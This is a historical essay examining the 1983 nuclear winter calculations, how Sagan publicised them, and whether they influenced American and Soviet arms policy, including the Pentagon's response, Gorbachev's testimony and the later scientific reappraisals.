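The group knew that leaving winds out of its model mattered. Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that preliminary estimates suggested the real cooling in the Northern Hemisphere might be about 30 percent smaller, a fall of perhaps 30 degrees instead of 40. He left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". Engineers do the same when they design bridges, but a reader who wants to know the most likely outcome needs the corrected figure. He also left out effects that might have made the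 cold last more than a year, so not all of his choices favoured the worst case. Later models that included winds and oceans predicted even less cooling.

The inputs were at least as uncertain as the model. The amount of sunlight blocked depends on how much burns, what share of it becomes smoke, how much of the smoke is washed out by rain and how dark the smoke is. If each of these four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be 16 times too high or too low. To account for this, the group simulated several dozen wars, some with the values they considered most likely and others with "severe" values that were worse but still plausible.

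### 5,000 megatons and 100 megatons

Sagan described five of these wars in *Foreign Affairs*, and the political argument relied mostly on two of them. The baseline was a full-scale war between the superpowers, with most of the explosive power used on military targets. In the other, 1,000 small warheads burned the centres of 100 large cities in NATO and Warsaw Pact countries and hit nothing else.

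| | Baseline war | Attack on cities alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total explosive yield | 5,000 megatons | 100 megatons |
| Number of explosions | 10,400 | 1,000 |
| Yield of each warhead | 0.1 to 10 megatons | 0.1 megatons |
| Share of yield exploded at ground level | 57% | None |
| Share of yield used on cities or industry | 20% | 100% |
| Share of burned inner-city material that rises as smoke | 1.1% | 3.3% |
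| Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere | A few percent of normal | A few percent of normal |

The attack on cities used about 0.8 percent of the explosive yield of the world's strategic weapons and a fiftieth of the yield used in the baseline war. Sagan wrote in *Parade* that the cold and dark would still be almost as severe as in the baseline war. The cold would end sooner, with land temperatures returning to within a degree of normal in less than 300 days. In the baseline war, the effects were still continuing when the calculation stopped.

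Where the bombs fell explains much of this. Most of the yield in the baseline war went to targets outside cities, and more than half of it exploded at ground level, which makes dust, whereas every warhead in the small war started a fire in a city, where there was plenty of fuel. Also, beyond a certain amount of soot, extra smoke makes little difference because hardly any sunlight is left to block.

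But the calculations for the two wars also used different assumptions about smoke. In both, fires burned 100 kilograms of material per square metre of city centre, but the share that became smoke was three times as high in the small war. This gave about 3,300 tonnes of smoke per square kilometre, compared with 1,100 in the baseline. With the baseline's share, the small war's attack on cities would have produced a third as much smoke. The result for the small war may still have been right, but it was less certain than its prominence suggested.

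The 100-megaton case mattered more politically because a 5,000-megaton war would be a disaster even without a nuclear winter. Sagan cited a World Health Organization estimate that a war on that scale would kill 1.1 billion people outright and seriously injure as many again. A government willing to risk that might not change its plans because of a nuclear winter. But if 100 megatons was enough to cause one, halving the arsenals would barely reduce the danger, and Britain, France or China might one day be able to cause a nuclear winter alone.

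The small war also weakened the case for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Sagan wrote that, by optimistic estimates, 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles would get through. The two arsenals held about 18,000 strategic warheads, so even 5 percent would be 900, close to the number of explosions in the small war. Even a perfect shield would not help a country whose own attack had set the other side's cities on fire. This was a serious problem for Gray and Payne's strategy, which relied on such defences.

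The result applied much less to the Pentagon's limited nuclear options, because nobody planning such a strike would have aimed at the centres of 100 cities. Sagan thought a war could destroy 10 or 20 cities without changing the climate. His objection to limited strikes was the older one that they would probably not stay limited.

### The biologists' report

In April 1983, 40 biologists met to consider what the TTAPS results would mean for living things. Paul Ehrlich of Stanford and 19 others, including Sagan, wrote up the conclusions in a companion paper for *Science*. They expected the climatic effects of a large war to be enough, even without the direct deaths, to destroy civilization in at least the Northern Hemisphere, where there might eventually be no human survivors.

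In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan described several ways the effects of nuclear war could combine. Survivors who could no longer farm would turn to wild food just as the cold and dark were killing it. Darkness could stop the growth of the microscopic plants that feed fish. After the smoke cleared, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground because the explosions had damaged the ozone layer, and radiation and ultraviolet light together could weaken people's immune systems. Birds are more sensitive to radiation than insects, so pests and the diseases they carry might spread.

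Tropical species were a particular concern because two-thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator and would struggle to survive a sudden chill. The cold would reach them only if smoke crossed from north to south. Sagan thought there was substantial evidence that it would, because the heated smoke would change the circulation of the atmosphere. But the TTAPS model could not show this because it simulated only vertical air movement.

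Ehrlich and his colleagues thought that almost any realistic nuclear exchange between the superpowers would probably cause a mass extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. In that event, they said, they could not exclude human extinction, though they did not call it likely. Sagan acknowledged that nobody had tested the combined effects of cold, darkness, poisonous smoke and radiation on living things, even in an aquarium.

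For Sagan, the possibility of extinction was enough. Some people had told him that the difference between several hundred million deaths and everyone's death was only a factor of ten. He replied that if the population stayed the same size, people lived for about 100 years and the species lasted ten million years, some 500 trillion people were yet to be born. By that measure, extinction was about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

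How much future people count matters to the third premise of the shared-catastrophe argument, that the catastrophe is worse than losing to the rival. If they count as much as Sagan thought, a small chance of extinction outweighs almost any political defeat. People who give them little weight could accept all the science and still prefer risking extinction to losing.

### Why a successful first strike could ruin the attacker

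Sagan's policy argument depended on a threshold amount of smoke or dust, below which the climate would change little and above which the effects would quickly become severe. He put the threshold for smoke at about 100 million tonnes, released more or less at once. By his figures, the burning cities and suburbs in the baseline war would release nearly 140 million. He estimated that a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at ground level, would reach the threshold, and he used 500 to 2,000 warheads as his working range.

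He then considered a surprise attack on the other side's nuclear forces. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 land-based strategic missiles and the United States about 1,050. Each side also had several dozen bomber bases, command posts and submarine ports. An attacker needed two or three warheads for each target, or between 2,200 and 4,500 in all. Many missile silos stood among fields and brush, but other targets were close enough to forests or towns that hitting them would start large fires. The strike would therefore be near the threshold and perhaps well above it.

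Until then the danger of striking first had come from retaliation. An attacker could hope to destroy most of the enemy's missiles, then force a surrender by threatening to use its remaining weapons. Sagan argued that the attacker would now suffer even if the attacked nation "does not lift a finger to retaliate", because winds would bring the cold to the attacker's own country, and he imagined a victory that lasted ten days.

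If Sagan was right, self-deterrence would work even on a leader who did not fear the enemy. It would also make the side that feared attack safer, and he hoped this would remove one of the main reasons for building more weapons.

The claim that a disarming strike would be suicide was much less certain, on Sagan's own numbers, than the claim that burning cities would be. An attack on silos alone would make more dust than smoke. The dust threshold of 2,000 to 3,000 explosions applied to large warheads at ground level, but Sagan put the yield of a typical warhead at only half a megaton. A careful attacker who avoided towns and forests might believe that it could strike without causing a nuclear winter.

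Sagan saw that planners might try to avoid a nuclear winter by using very accurate warheads of one to ten kilotons that would burrow into the ground before exploding. A one-kiloton explosion two or three metres down would dig a crater about 60 metres wide and start few fires, so several thousand of these might not bring on a nuclear winter. He thought they would be dangerous to build because the other side would see them as preparation for a first strike that was safe for the attacker.

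A state might also strike below the threshold and expect its victim to hold back for fear of crossing it. Sagan thought such an attack would fail because each superpower had too many targets for a small strike to disarm it, and the victim could hit a few cities immediately or wait months for the smoke to clear. He was less sure about Britain, France and China, whose forces were smaller, although British and French submarines would probably survive.

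### Cutting the arsenals below the threshold

The two superpowers together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, meant for use against each other's homelands. Counting shorter-range weapons, they had close to 50,000 warheads, with a combined yield of nearly 15,000 megatons. Sagan wanted to cut the strategic arsenals by more than 90 percent. His working range of 500 to 2,000 warheads was about 3 to 11 percent of the strategic total, and he said that a prudent government should aim for fewer than 500.

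This was far more than the main proposals of the time would have achieved. A freeze would only have stopped the arsenals from growing. Sagan calculated that "build-down", in which each side gave up more old warheads than it added new ones, would not bring the total below the threshold until about 2020. He thought the diplomat George Kennan's proposal to halve the arsenals quickly and then go further could do so by 2000.

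The argument about first strikes weakens the case for these cuts, because the existing weapons would be less dangerous if leaders understood that a large attack would ruin their own country. Sagan answered that leaders do not always control events. Accidents, computer failures, unauthorised launches or madness in high office could start a war that no rational person would choose. Deterrence, including self-deterrence, would not prevent such a war, but smaller arsenals would limit the damage.

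The harder question was how to cut 18,000 warheads to a few hundred without tempting one side to attack during the reductions. With fewer silos to hit, an attacker could destroy nearly all of them and stay below the threshold for nuclear winter. Hidden warheads would also matter more. Sagan proposed that both sides keep forces that could survive an attack, such as submarines, until late in the process, and suggested that each help the other build them. He thought satellites and other methods could verify the early and middle stages. He said much less about the last few hundred warheads, where someone making the adversary argument would expect cheating to matter most.

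### Going public in October

The TTAPS group was already circulating a report in March 1983, according to Portside. From 22 to 26 April almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the work. Some of the pressure to keep quiet came from inside NASA, which employed three of the group. Clarence Syvertson, the director of the Ames centre, feared antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack asked Sagan to step in, according to Smithsonian magazine, and Sagan persuaded Syvertson to drop his objections.

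On 30 October, Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than ten million people. A two-day conference in Washington began the next day and presented the findings to the press. *Science* did not publish the TTAPS and biology papers until 23 December.

Publicists had helped prepare the launch. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, quotes one of them, named Porter. Porter thought the American invasion of Grenada a few days earlier had helped, because the military restricted reporters so tightly that they came home with little to write about and needed another story.

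The case for going public early starts with Sagan's argument that the finding could deter war only if leaders and voters knew about it. According to Smithsonian magazine, he also believed that a scientific paper would not be enough to reach officials who thought a nuclear war could be won or survived. The scientists said openly that they wanted to promote arms control, according to AIP's history. Reviewers at the April meeting had also examined the work, in larger numbers and probably more rigorously than a journal's two or three referees would have.

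But scientists who had not been in Cambridge had no published paper to check while newspapers repeated its conclusions. Sagan expected the problem to take decades to solve, so waiting eight weeks for publication would have done little harm. Launching the result as a campaign also gave people who disliked the campaign a reason to distrust the result. Sagan's fame made this worse, because the public came to think of nuclear winter as his theory, and opponents could attack him instead of the calculations.

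The *Parade* article was also less careful than the one in *Foreign Affairs*. It gave a typical strategic warhead a yield of 2 megatons, four times the figure Sagan used in the journal. It said that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results and that there seemed to be agreement on the overall conclusion. Sagan did warn *Parade* readers that the group might have missed something and that the effects could be milder. But he also told them that the group had worked out how the particles would spread in longitude and latitude, although he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the detailed calculations had neglected this spread.

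Sagan's decision to publish early, in October, is easier to defend than his omission of the model's limitations. He could still have told *Parade* readers that the model had no winds and that the real cooling might be a third smaller.

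## What nuclear winter changed in Washington and Moscow

Sagan wanted governments to know about the danger, and parts of the American government were already studying it. According to an account that Portside reprinted in 2024, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated in a 1983 internal study that a full-scale nuclear war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. In February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for studying the effects of nuclear weapons, gave a briefing on the "atmospheric trauma" that such a war would cause. The National Security Archive (2022) has published the briefing.

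### Congress asks what will change

Congress held its first hearing on the subject in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks published their article. Scouras and colleagues list several more occasions in 1984 and 1985 when Sagan, other nuclear winter scientists and their critics testified. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic congressman from Colorado, helped turn this interest into a legal requirement. In the spring of 1984 he brought members of Congress together to hear Sagan debate Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and now promoted missile defence. He and several colleagues then proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill.

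The resulting law required Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, to publish an assessment of the science by 1 March 1985. He also had to explain what the science meant for strategy, targeting, weapons purchases, arms control and civil defence, and how the Pentagon would use the findings in its policies. These requirements made it harder for him to respond with a promise of more research.

Research also increased. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, asked for a plan to coordinate the work of several agencies. A panel of government and university scientists produced it in February 1985 as the *Interagency Research Report for Assessing Climatic Effects of Nuclear War*, a report from NOAA, the government's ocean and weather agency. The plan set priorities for reducing the uncertainties but did not address weapons policy.

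### Reagan's remark of February 1985

On 11 February 1985, reporters from *The New York Times* asked Reagan whether he wanted his missile defences to protect the whole population or only missile sites. He wanted to stop all or most of the missiles, wherever they were going. He explained that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could end in "no victory for anyone" because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it" (Reagan Library, 1985). He recalled that a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. He thought the nuclear winter scientists were describing was possible.

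Reagan accepted, at least as a possibility, that a nuclear war would ruin the winner along with the loser, but he used the point to argue for missile defence. In the same interview he said he would continue missile defence research even if the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in offensive weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan to Push ‘Star Wars’ Even After Arms Ban*, he had never said so explicitly before. A Retro Report documentary quotes the remark about nuclear winter without the surrounding discussion of missile defence, which makes it sound more like a plea for disarmament than it was.

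Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative seven months before Sagan's article on nuclear winter appeared in *Parade*, so nuclear winter cannot have been his original reason for the programme, but it gave him another argument for it.

### The Pentagon's answer

Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted the basic mechanism but said no one could yet predict how cold it would become or for how long. A panel of Pentagon science advisers had found that, given what was then known, a nuclear war might cause months of freezing weather or have no long-term effect on the climate. To illustrate the uncertainty, Weinberger cited a study of fires in the countryside around 3,500 hypothetical targets. Its smoke estimate was about a thirtieth of the comparable TTAPS figure for July and almost a three-hundredth for January.

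He told Congress that policy did not need to change. He thought the possibility of a nuclear winter strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, but that the United States was already doing that in the right way, through deterrence, arms control and missile defence. He added that officials had reached the same conclusion whenever scientists had raised another possible global effect of nuclear weapons. If officials would have kept the same policy however severe the effects, the research could not have influenced it much.

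Weinberger argued mainly against relying on self-deterrence, the idea that fear of nuclear winter might hold Soviet leaders back and so let the United States deter them with fewer weapons. He said this would work only if those leaders believed in nuclear winter, expected it to follow every kind of attack the United States had to deter, and acted on that belief in a crisis. Washington would probably never be certain what they believed, and it could not know how they would act until a crisis came. It therefore needed forces that would deter a Soviet leader who did not fear nuclear winter.

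This is a good reason not to rely on self-deterrence, but a weaker defence of American plans, because smoke from burning Soviet cities could also cool the United States. A president who believed that might hesitate to order a large retaliation, and Soviet leaders might count on his hesitation. Weinberger discussed the effect of such fears only on Soviet leaders. Scouras and colleagues suggest why American officials might prefer not to raise the matter: publicising the danger could make adversaries think the United States was afraid to use its own weapons. Khrushchev had made a similar complaint about Malenkov in 1955.

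Weinberger then described the Pentagon's existing programmes as protection against a nuclear winter. Over about 20 years, he wrote, the United States had cut the number of its nuclear weapons by roughly 30 percent and their total explosive yield by nearly three-quarters, partly because more accurate weapons could destroy their targets with smaller explosions. He added that the United States did not aim at civilians and that better communications would make it easier to stop a war before it spread. He objected to a nuclear freeze because it would prevent the United States from replacing old weapons with more precise ones. He acknowledged that all these policies began before anyone was studying the climatic effects.

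Accurate, low-yield weapons would probably start fewer fires if an attacker used them against isolated targets. But many factories, headquarters and railway yards are in cities, so a policy of not aiming at civilians does not keep bombs away from cities. All the warheads in Sagan's 100-megaton case were small.

Weinberger argued that even a single layer of missile interceptors might do more to limit the climatic effects than any arms reductions Moscow was likely to accept soon. Critics expected the Soviet Union to respond to a shield by building more missiles. He answered that it had quadrupled its weapons since 1972, when a treaty left the United States open to attack, so a lack of defences had not encouraged restraint. In making these arguments, he did not address Sagan's calculation that, even on an optimistic estimate, enough warheads would get through to burn 100 cities.

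Weinberger admitted that the arms cuts achievable in the near future would do little to reduce the consequences of a war in which both sides used most of their weapons. The administration was proposing to reduce each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, while Sagan's threshold was between 500 and 2,000 warheads for both countries together.

Weinberger mentioned some new measures that might help, including the burrowing warheads Sagan had warned against. Another was to explode warheads closer to the ground, which could shrink the area set on fire but increase radioactive fallout. Weinberger wanted more reliable science before choosing between such risks.

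Civil defence plans also stayed the same, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency thought it impractical to change them until scientists knew more. That summer a consulting firm, Palomar, told the Defense Nuclear Agency that moving people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The newspaper believed Palomar's report, which was not official policy, was the first independent study of nuclear winter's policy implications prepared for the Pentagon.

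### After the report

On 14 March 1985 Sagan and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who was sceptical of arms control, testified about the report before the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs (1985). One concern at the hearing was that the Pentagon had accepted the idea of nuclear winter only several decades into the nuclear age, so there might be other effects that nobody had yet discovered. Another was the Pentagon's request for $2.5 million for nuclear winter research in the coming year, which was six times its 1983 spending but less than a thousandth of its request for missile defence.

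Congress was not satisfied with the Pentagon's report. Scouras and colleagues recount that Congress asked the Pentagon to redo it in 1986 and passed a law requiring the administration to talk to the Soviet Union about joint studies of the effects of nuclear war. The General Accounting Office (1986), which audited the government for Congress, did its own review of the science and the policy questions, titled *Nuclear Winter: Uncertainties Surround the Long-Term Effects of Nuclear War*.

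Congress made officials study nuclear winter and explain their policies in public, but it did not make them change any weapon, target list or negotiating position.

### Hawks and doves

Others besides Weinberger found support in nuclear winter for what they already wanted. Rueter and Kalil reviewed the American debate in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991) and found that hawks used nuclear winter to argue for limited nuclear options, new weapons, warheads that did less damage to the environment, and missile defence. Doves used it to argue for arms control, complete disarmament, or relying on the threat of mutual destruction.

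Hawks argued that if smoke from burning cities caused a nuclear winter, the United States needed to be able to fight without burning cities. That meant accurate, low-yield warheads, plans for limited strikes and defences for its own cities. Colin Gray, who had called in 1980 for a strategy to win a nuclear war, was among the strategists who wrote about the finding.

Doves replied that nobody could be sure of stopping a nuclear war once it began. Weapons that seemed safer to use might make leaders more willing to start one, and the war could then grow past the threshold anyway. In a March 1985 television clip included by Retro Report, Wirth said the implication was to build fewer weapons, not more. Rueter and Kalil note that Sagan and Turco later wrote that if research put the threshold at about 100 weapons on each side, governments should move quickly to abolition.

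Rueter and Kalil concluded that both camps had responded ideologically, and they compared the debate about nuclear strategy to theology. They preferred a "pragmatic Center" of analysts with more flexible views. Romero (1984), in a RAND paper on what nuclear winter meant for American and Soviet strategy, had similarly worried that politics might prevent a sober discussion of what to do. He expected further research to produce both confirming and contradictory results without necessarily settling the matter.

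The charge of ideology is fair against anyone who accepted the science only when it was useful. But hawks and doves also disagreed about whether a nuclear war could stay small, which the TTAPS group had not studied. The finding made a large war look worse but did not change how hard it would be to keep a small one from growing. It gave people who thought leaders could control escalation a new reason to prepare for limited wars, and people who thought they could not a new reason to get rid of the weapons.

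The shared-catastrophe argument has a gap. Even if everyone agrees that both sides would lose, joint restraint follows only if nothing else would reduce the danger enough. Hawks thought that better weapons and defences would reduce it enough.

### Soviet research on nuclear winter

Soviet scientists took part from the beginning. Some joined the Washington conference of October 1983 by satellite, and Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist with a popular science programme on Soviet television, discussed the findings on American television from Moscow. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that Kapitsa noticed Lord Byron had written "Darkness", a poem about a world whose sun has gone out, in the cold summer of 1816 after the eruption of Tambora.

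Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov carried out the best-known Soviet calculation, using a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere. Unlike the TTAPS model, it could represent winds and the difference between land and sea. Soviet spokesmen presented the result as independent confirmation that a nuclear war would have severe and lasting effects on the climate.

Weinberger rejected that description. He wrote that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had borrowed an obsolete American model, and that Soviet researchers in general had taken their war scenarios and their soot and dust estimates from the worst cases in other people's work. He was right that the Soviet work could not confirm the amount of smoke. If the TTAPS group had overestimated it, the Soviet team would have repeated the error.

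But the calculation did test whether, given that much smoke, winds and the warmth of the oceans would be enough to prevent a severe chill. Even an old, borrowed three-dimensional model can help to answer that, so it would have been fairer to call the Soviet work a partial check. Aleksandrov could not develop it much further. He disappeared in Madrid in the spring of 1985, and nobody has established what happened to him.

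### The charge of propaganda

Weinberger also accused Moscow of treating nuclear winter only as "an opportunity for propaganda". He wrote that Soviet scientists exaggerated their results in public, admitted this to foreign colleagues in private, and then repeated the claims at the next meeting. Some of their reports ended by asserting that any use of nuclear weapons would wipe out the human race. The Soviets had repeatedly ignored an American request for data from large fires and from their nuclear tests before 1963. Weinberger noted that the subject also gave Soviet researchers more access to American scientists who worked with supercomputers.

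Leon Gouré, an American political scientist who studied Soviet civil defence, gave Congress a similar account. Scouras and colleagues quote his testimony that the only policy conclusion Soviet sources drew from nuclear winter was that war had to be prevented, so the United States should agree to all Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet military doctrine or preparations to protect civilians.

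American intelligence agencies were more cautious in secret. In December 1984 they completed a joint assessment, the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*. They had debriefed a Soviet scientist who had recently defected, and they thought they understood the Soviet research fairly well. But they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed, according to an excerpt published by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files. They could only suggest what signs might appear if those leaders became worried.

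The Soviet government clearly used nuclear winter for propaganda, but that is weak evidence about whether its leaders believed in it. A government that feared nuclear winter would also have publicised it, in the hope of alarming Washington too.

### Velikhov and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

The finding's most likely route to Gorbachev was through Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He chaired the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defense of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. His three deputies were Kapitsa; Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's space research institute; and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian.

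In 1983 the committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group that von Hippel then chaired, about Reagan's missile defence speech. American physicists had helped persuade their Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that such defences would not work and would speed up the arms race, and the committee asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. They had not. Von Hippel and his colleagues travelled to Moscow that November. He learned only later that Velikhov was already one of Gorbachev's advisers.

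Von Hippel can point to decisions that this group influenced. Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet plans for laser defences in 1983. A year later, Sagdeev and Kokoshin recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet version of the American programme, and Gorbachev phased out most of the Soviet projects he had inherited. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group to set up earthquake sensors at the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, so that outsiders could check that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. Several members of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, disliked the idea. When Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov replied that the Americans had already arrived.

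These decisions show that Soviet scientists could change Gorbachev's policy. But none of the decisions required a belief in nuclear winter, and von Hippel does not attribute any of them to it.

### Gorbachev's own testimony

In the Retro Report documentary, von Hippel says that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that nuclear winter made him more concerned about nuclear war and the arms race. Gorbachev's best-known statement comes from an interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, published in *Salon* in September 2000. He recalled that Russian and American scientists had used models to show how destructive a nuclear winter would be to life on Earth, and said that knowing this had been "a great stimulus" to act.

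Gorbachev knew his own motives better than any historian can, but he was speaking about fifteen years after the decisions and had since founded an international environmental organisation. He also didn't name anything he would otherwise have done differently. People who have ended a dangerous rivalry may remember more good reasons for ending it than they had at the time.

In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, published in Arms Control Today, von Hippel (2026) credited the arms cuts to Gorbachev, the protesters in Western Europe and the United States, and Reagan. He did not mention nuclear winter.

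### What would show that the finding mattered

Many people took nuclear winter seriously, but that does not show that it changed what governments did. Better evidence would be a change in targeting to avoid large fires, a change in what a government offered in negotiations, or a contemporaneous document in which an official gave nuclear winter as a reason for a decision.

| Evidence of influence | What exists for Washington | What exists for Moscow |
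|---|---|---|
| Documents from the time | Research plans, and a report to Congress defending existing policy | Public warnings, but no known decision that cites nuclear winter |
| Changes in targeting or weapons | Plans still included attacks on cities, according to Rueter and Kalil | No public sign of a change in doctrine, according to Gouré |
| Changes in negotiating position | The same proposed cut of about a third in 1982 and 1985 | Much bolder proposals from 1985, with several possible causes |
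| Later testimony | No mention in Weinberger's memoir, according to Rueter and Kalil | Gorbachev's statement in 2000 |

The American negotiating position is especially useful for judging the effect of the nuclear winter finding because Reagan set it out beforehand. In May 1982 he called for equal ceilings on strategic warheads at least a third below existing levels, and in March 1985 Weinberger was still describing a cut of about a third. Reagan's position on intermediate-range missiles also predated the finding. In November 1981 he offered to cancel the American deployments in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own missiles, and the 1987 treaty grew out of that offer.

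The eventual cuts were also too small to remove the danger as Sagan had defined it. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 allowed each country 6,000 strategic warheads. The total of 12,000 was six times the upper end of his working range.

Gorbachev's positions changed much more. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests in the summer of 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed that all countries give up nuclear weapons by 2000. The Soviet Union and the United States would begin by halving the weapons that could reach each other's territory. A leader who believed that even a small fraction of the arsenals could ruin the world might propose this, but so might one who feared nuclear war for any other reason. A Soviet demand for a limit just below the nuclear winter threshold would have been much stronger evidence that the theory influenced him.

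Evidence of nuclear winter's influence is harder to find because both countries kept their war plans secret, and officials may have taken account of smoke without saying so. American officials were still considering the subject after 1985. The National Security Archive lists an interagency study from 1988 that projected "severe disruption" of food production and distribution. Scouras and colleagues reviewed published work and government papers released under the Freedom of Information Act, and found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant impact on the arms reductions of the late 1980s.

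### Other explanations for the arms cuts

Gorbachev had an economic reason to end the arms race. The Soviet economy was growing slowly, and the price of oil, its most important export, fell by more than half in early 1986. That October, shortly before he met Reagan in Reykjavik, he warned the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities. Notes that his aide Anatoly Chernyaev took at the time show Gorbachev himself connecting this reason with his policy, and that kind of evidence is missing for nuclear winter.

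Economic strain does not explain everything, though. We might expect a poor country to cut its tank armies first and keep its nuclear weapons, which are a relatively cheap way to deter an attack. Gorbachev's wish to abolish nuclear weapons suggests that he was worried about more than their cost.

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl gave Gorbachev another reason for concern. In a televised address on 14 May 1986, less than three weeks after the explosion, he said it had shown what an "abyss" would open if nuclear war came, and he extended the halt in Soviet nuclear tests. Chernobyl may help explain why he kept going after Washington turned him down, but it cannot explain the halt or the abolition plan, which both came earlier.

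In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner credits public protest, which also began before the nuclear winter findings. The findings may have influenced policy indirectly by giving protesters a new argument in 1983, but it is hard to say how much, since the movement had grown without them.

The remaining explanation is what the two leaders already believed. It fits Reagan well, because he hated nuclear weapons long before 1983. The nuclear winter finding appears to have confirmed his fears and strengthened his attachment to missile defence.

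Gorbachev's case is different because of the timing. Sagan's article appeared more than a year before Gorbachev became leader in March 1985, and Velikhov was among his advisers, so nuclear winter could have helped form the convictions he brought to office. If it did, we should not expect to find it in the papers behind any one decision, and his later statement may be the best evidence we will get. That evidence shows, at most, that nuclear winter was one of several reasons Gorbachev feared nuclear war.

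### Rubinson and Badash

Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, criticizes historians for largely dismissing nuclear winter as a political movement. He argues that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons, despite disputes about its science and politics, and also resonated in the Soviet Union. In his view, the episode shows how powerful scientific arguments against nuclear weapons could be during the Cold War.

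Lawrence Badash, a historian of physics, is more doubtful about nuclear winter's effect on policy. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) he describes how the science developed, how Sagan and others publicised it, and how Congress and the administration responded. The government paid for research, but the Pentagon maintained that the arms buildup already under way would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter. Badash presents the episode partly as an example of the difficulties scientists face when they warn of a disaster that officials are not inclined to act on.

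Rubinson and Badash disagree more about what counts as influence than about American policy. Rubinson focuses on debate and protest, and nuclear winter mattered by that measure because Congress passed a law about it and both Reagan and Weinberger had to explain how their policies would deal with it. Badash gives more weight to whether the government changed course, and the record supports him on that question.

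Rubinson adds most on the Soviet side. Besides official scientists, he studies the Moscow Trust Group, a small peace movement independent of the state. The authorities harassed its members and put one of them, Vladimir Brodsky, on trial. Weinberger's charge of propaganda does not fit these activists, who had no reason to help the government that was prosecuting them.

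## The scientific dispute over nuclear winter and what it cost the argument

Scientists kept arguing about nuclear winter for years after Weinberger's report to Congress. They mostly agreed that enough soot in the stratosphere would chill the ground, but disagreed about how much would burn, how much of it would turn into soot, and how much of the soot would rise above the rain. Estimates of the cooling fell sharply in 1986. In newer models, from 2007 on, the cooling was milder than in the 1983 estimates but lasted much longer.

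### The National Research Council report

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, released *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* in December 1984 and published it as a book in 1985. Malhotra and Jaworek (2023) write in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* that the Pentagon had commissioned it.

The council's panel estimated the smoke from a 6,500-megaton war. Fires would cover 250,000 square kilometres of city, with 40 kilograms of burnable material per square metre. Three-quarters of that material would burn, and 4 percent of what burned would become smoke, producing 300 million tonnes. Rain would remove half of the smoke almost at once, and forest fires would add 30 million tonnes, for a total of 180 million. The TTAPS baseline was 225 million tonnes.

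None of these factors was well known, and the panel thought the total could be anywhere from 20 to 650 million tonnes. The low end was well under Sagan's threshold of 100 million. With the middle figure, summer temperatures in the interior of northern continents might fall by about 10 to 25°C. The panel saw a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone. Sagan could cite that warning to support his case, while Weinberger could cite the wide range of estimates.

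### Winds, rain and oceans

In the TTAPS model, smoke covered the whole hemisphere evenly from the first day. A critic writing in Reason pointed out in 1985 that patchy smoke always lets through more sunlight than the same amount spread evenly, because the gaps let in more extra light than the thicker patches block. A war lasting days or weeks would also spread the cooling over more time and make the coldest point less extreme.

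He also objected to the rainout and lofting assumptions. TTAPS assumed firestorm smoke would rise as high as 19 kilometres, but the plumes over Hamburg and Dresden in the Second World War had stayed below 10. When Joyce Penner of the Livermore laboratory simulated the smoke from a one-megaton explosion, half of what reached the stratosphere soon sank back, and she estimated that the other half carried almost three times the moisture needed to make rain. Some of the article's other points were weaker. It wrongly claimed that Hiroshima had no firestorm, and it compared the smoke from a war with the smoke the world produces every year, most of which stays low and washes out within days.

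The most damaging criticism came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose earlier work had supported nuclear winter. In the summer of 1986 they published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*, the journal that had carried Sagan's policy article. Their three-dimensional model included winds, an ocean that stayed warm, and rain that removed smoke from the lower atmosphere. In the model, a large war in July cooled land in the northern middle latitudes by roughly 10 to 15°C on average, compared with about 35°C in the TTAPS baseline, which assumed a planet with no ocean. A winter war caused much less cooling because there was less sunlight for the smoke to block.

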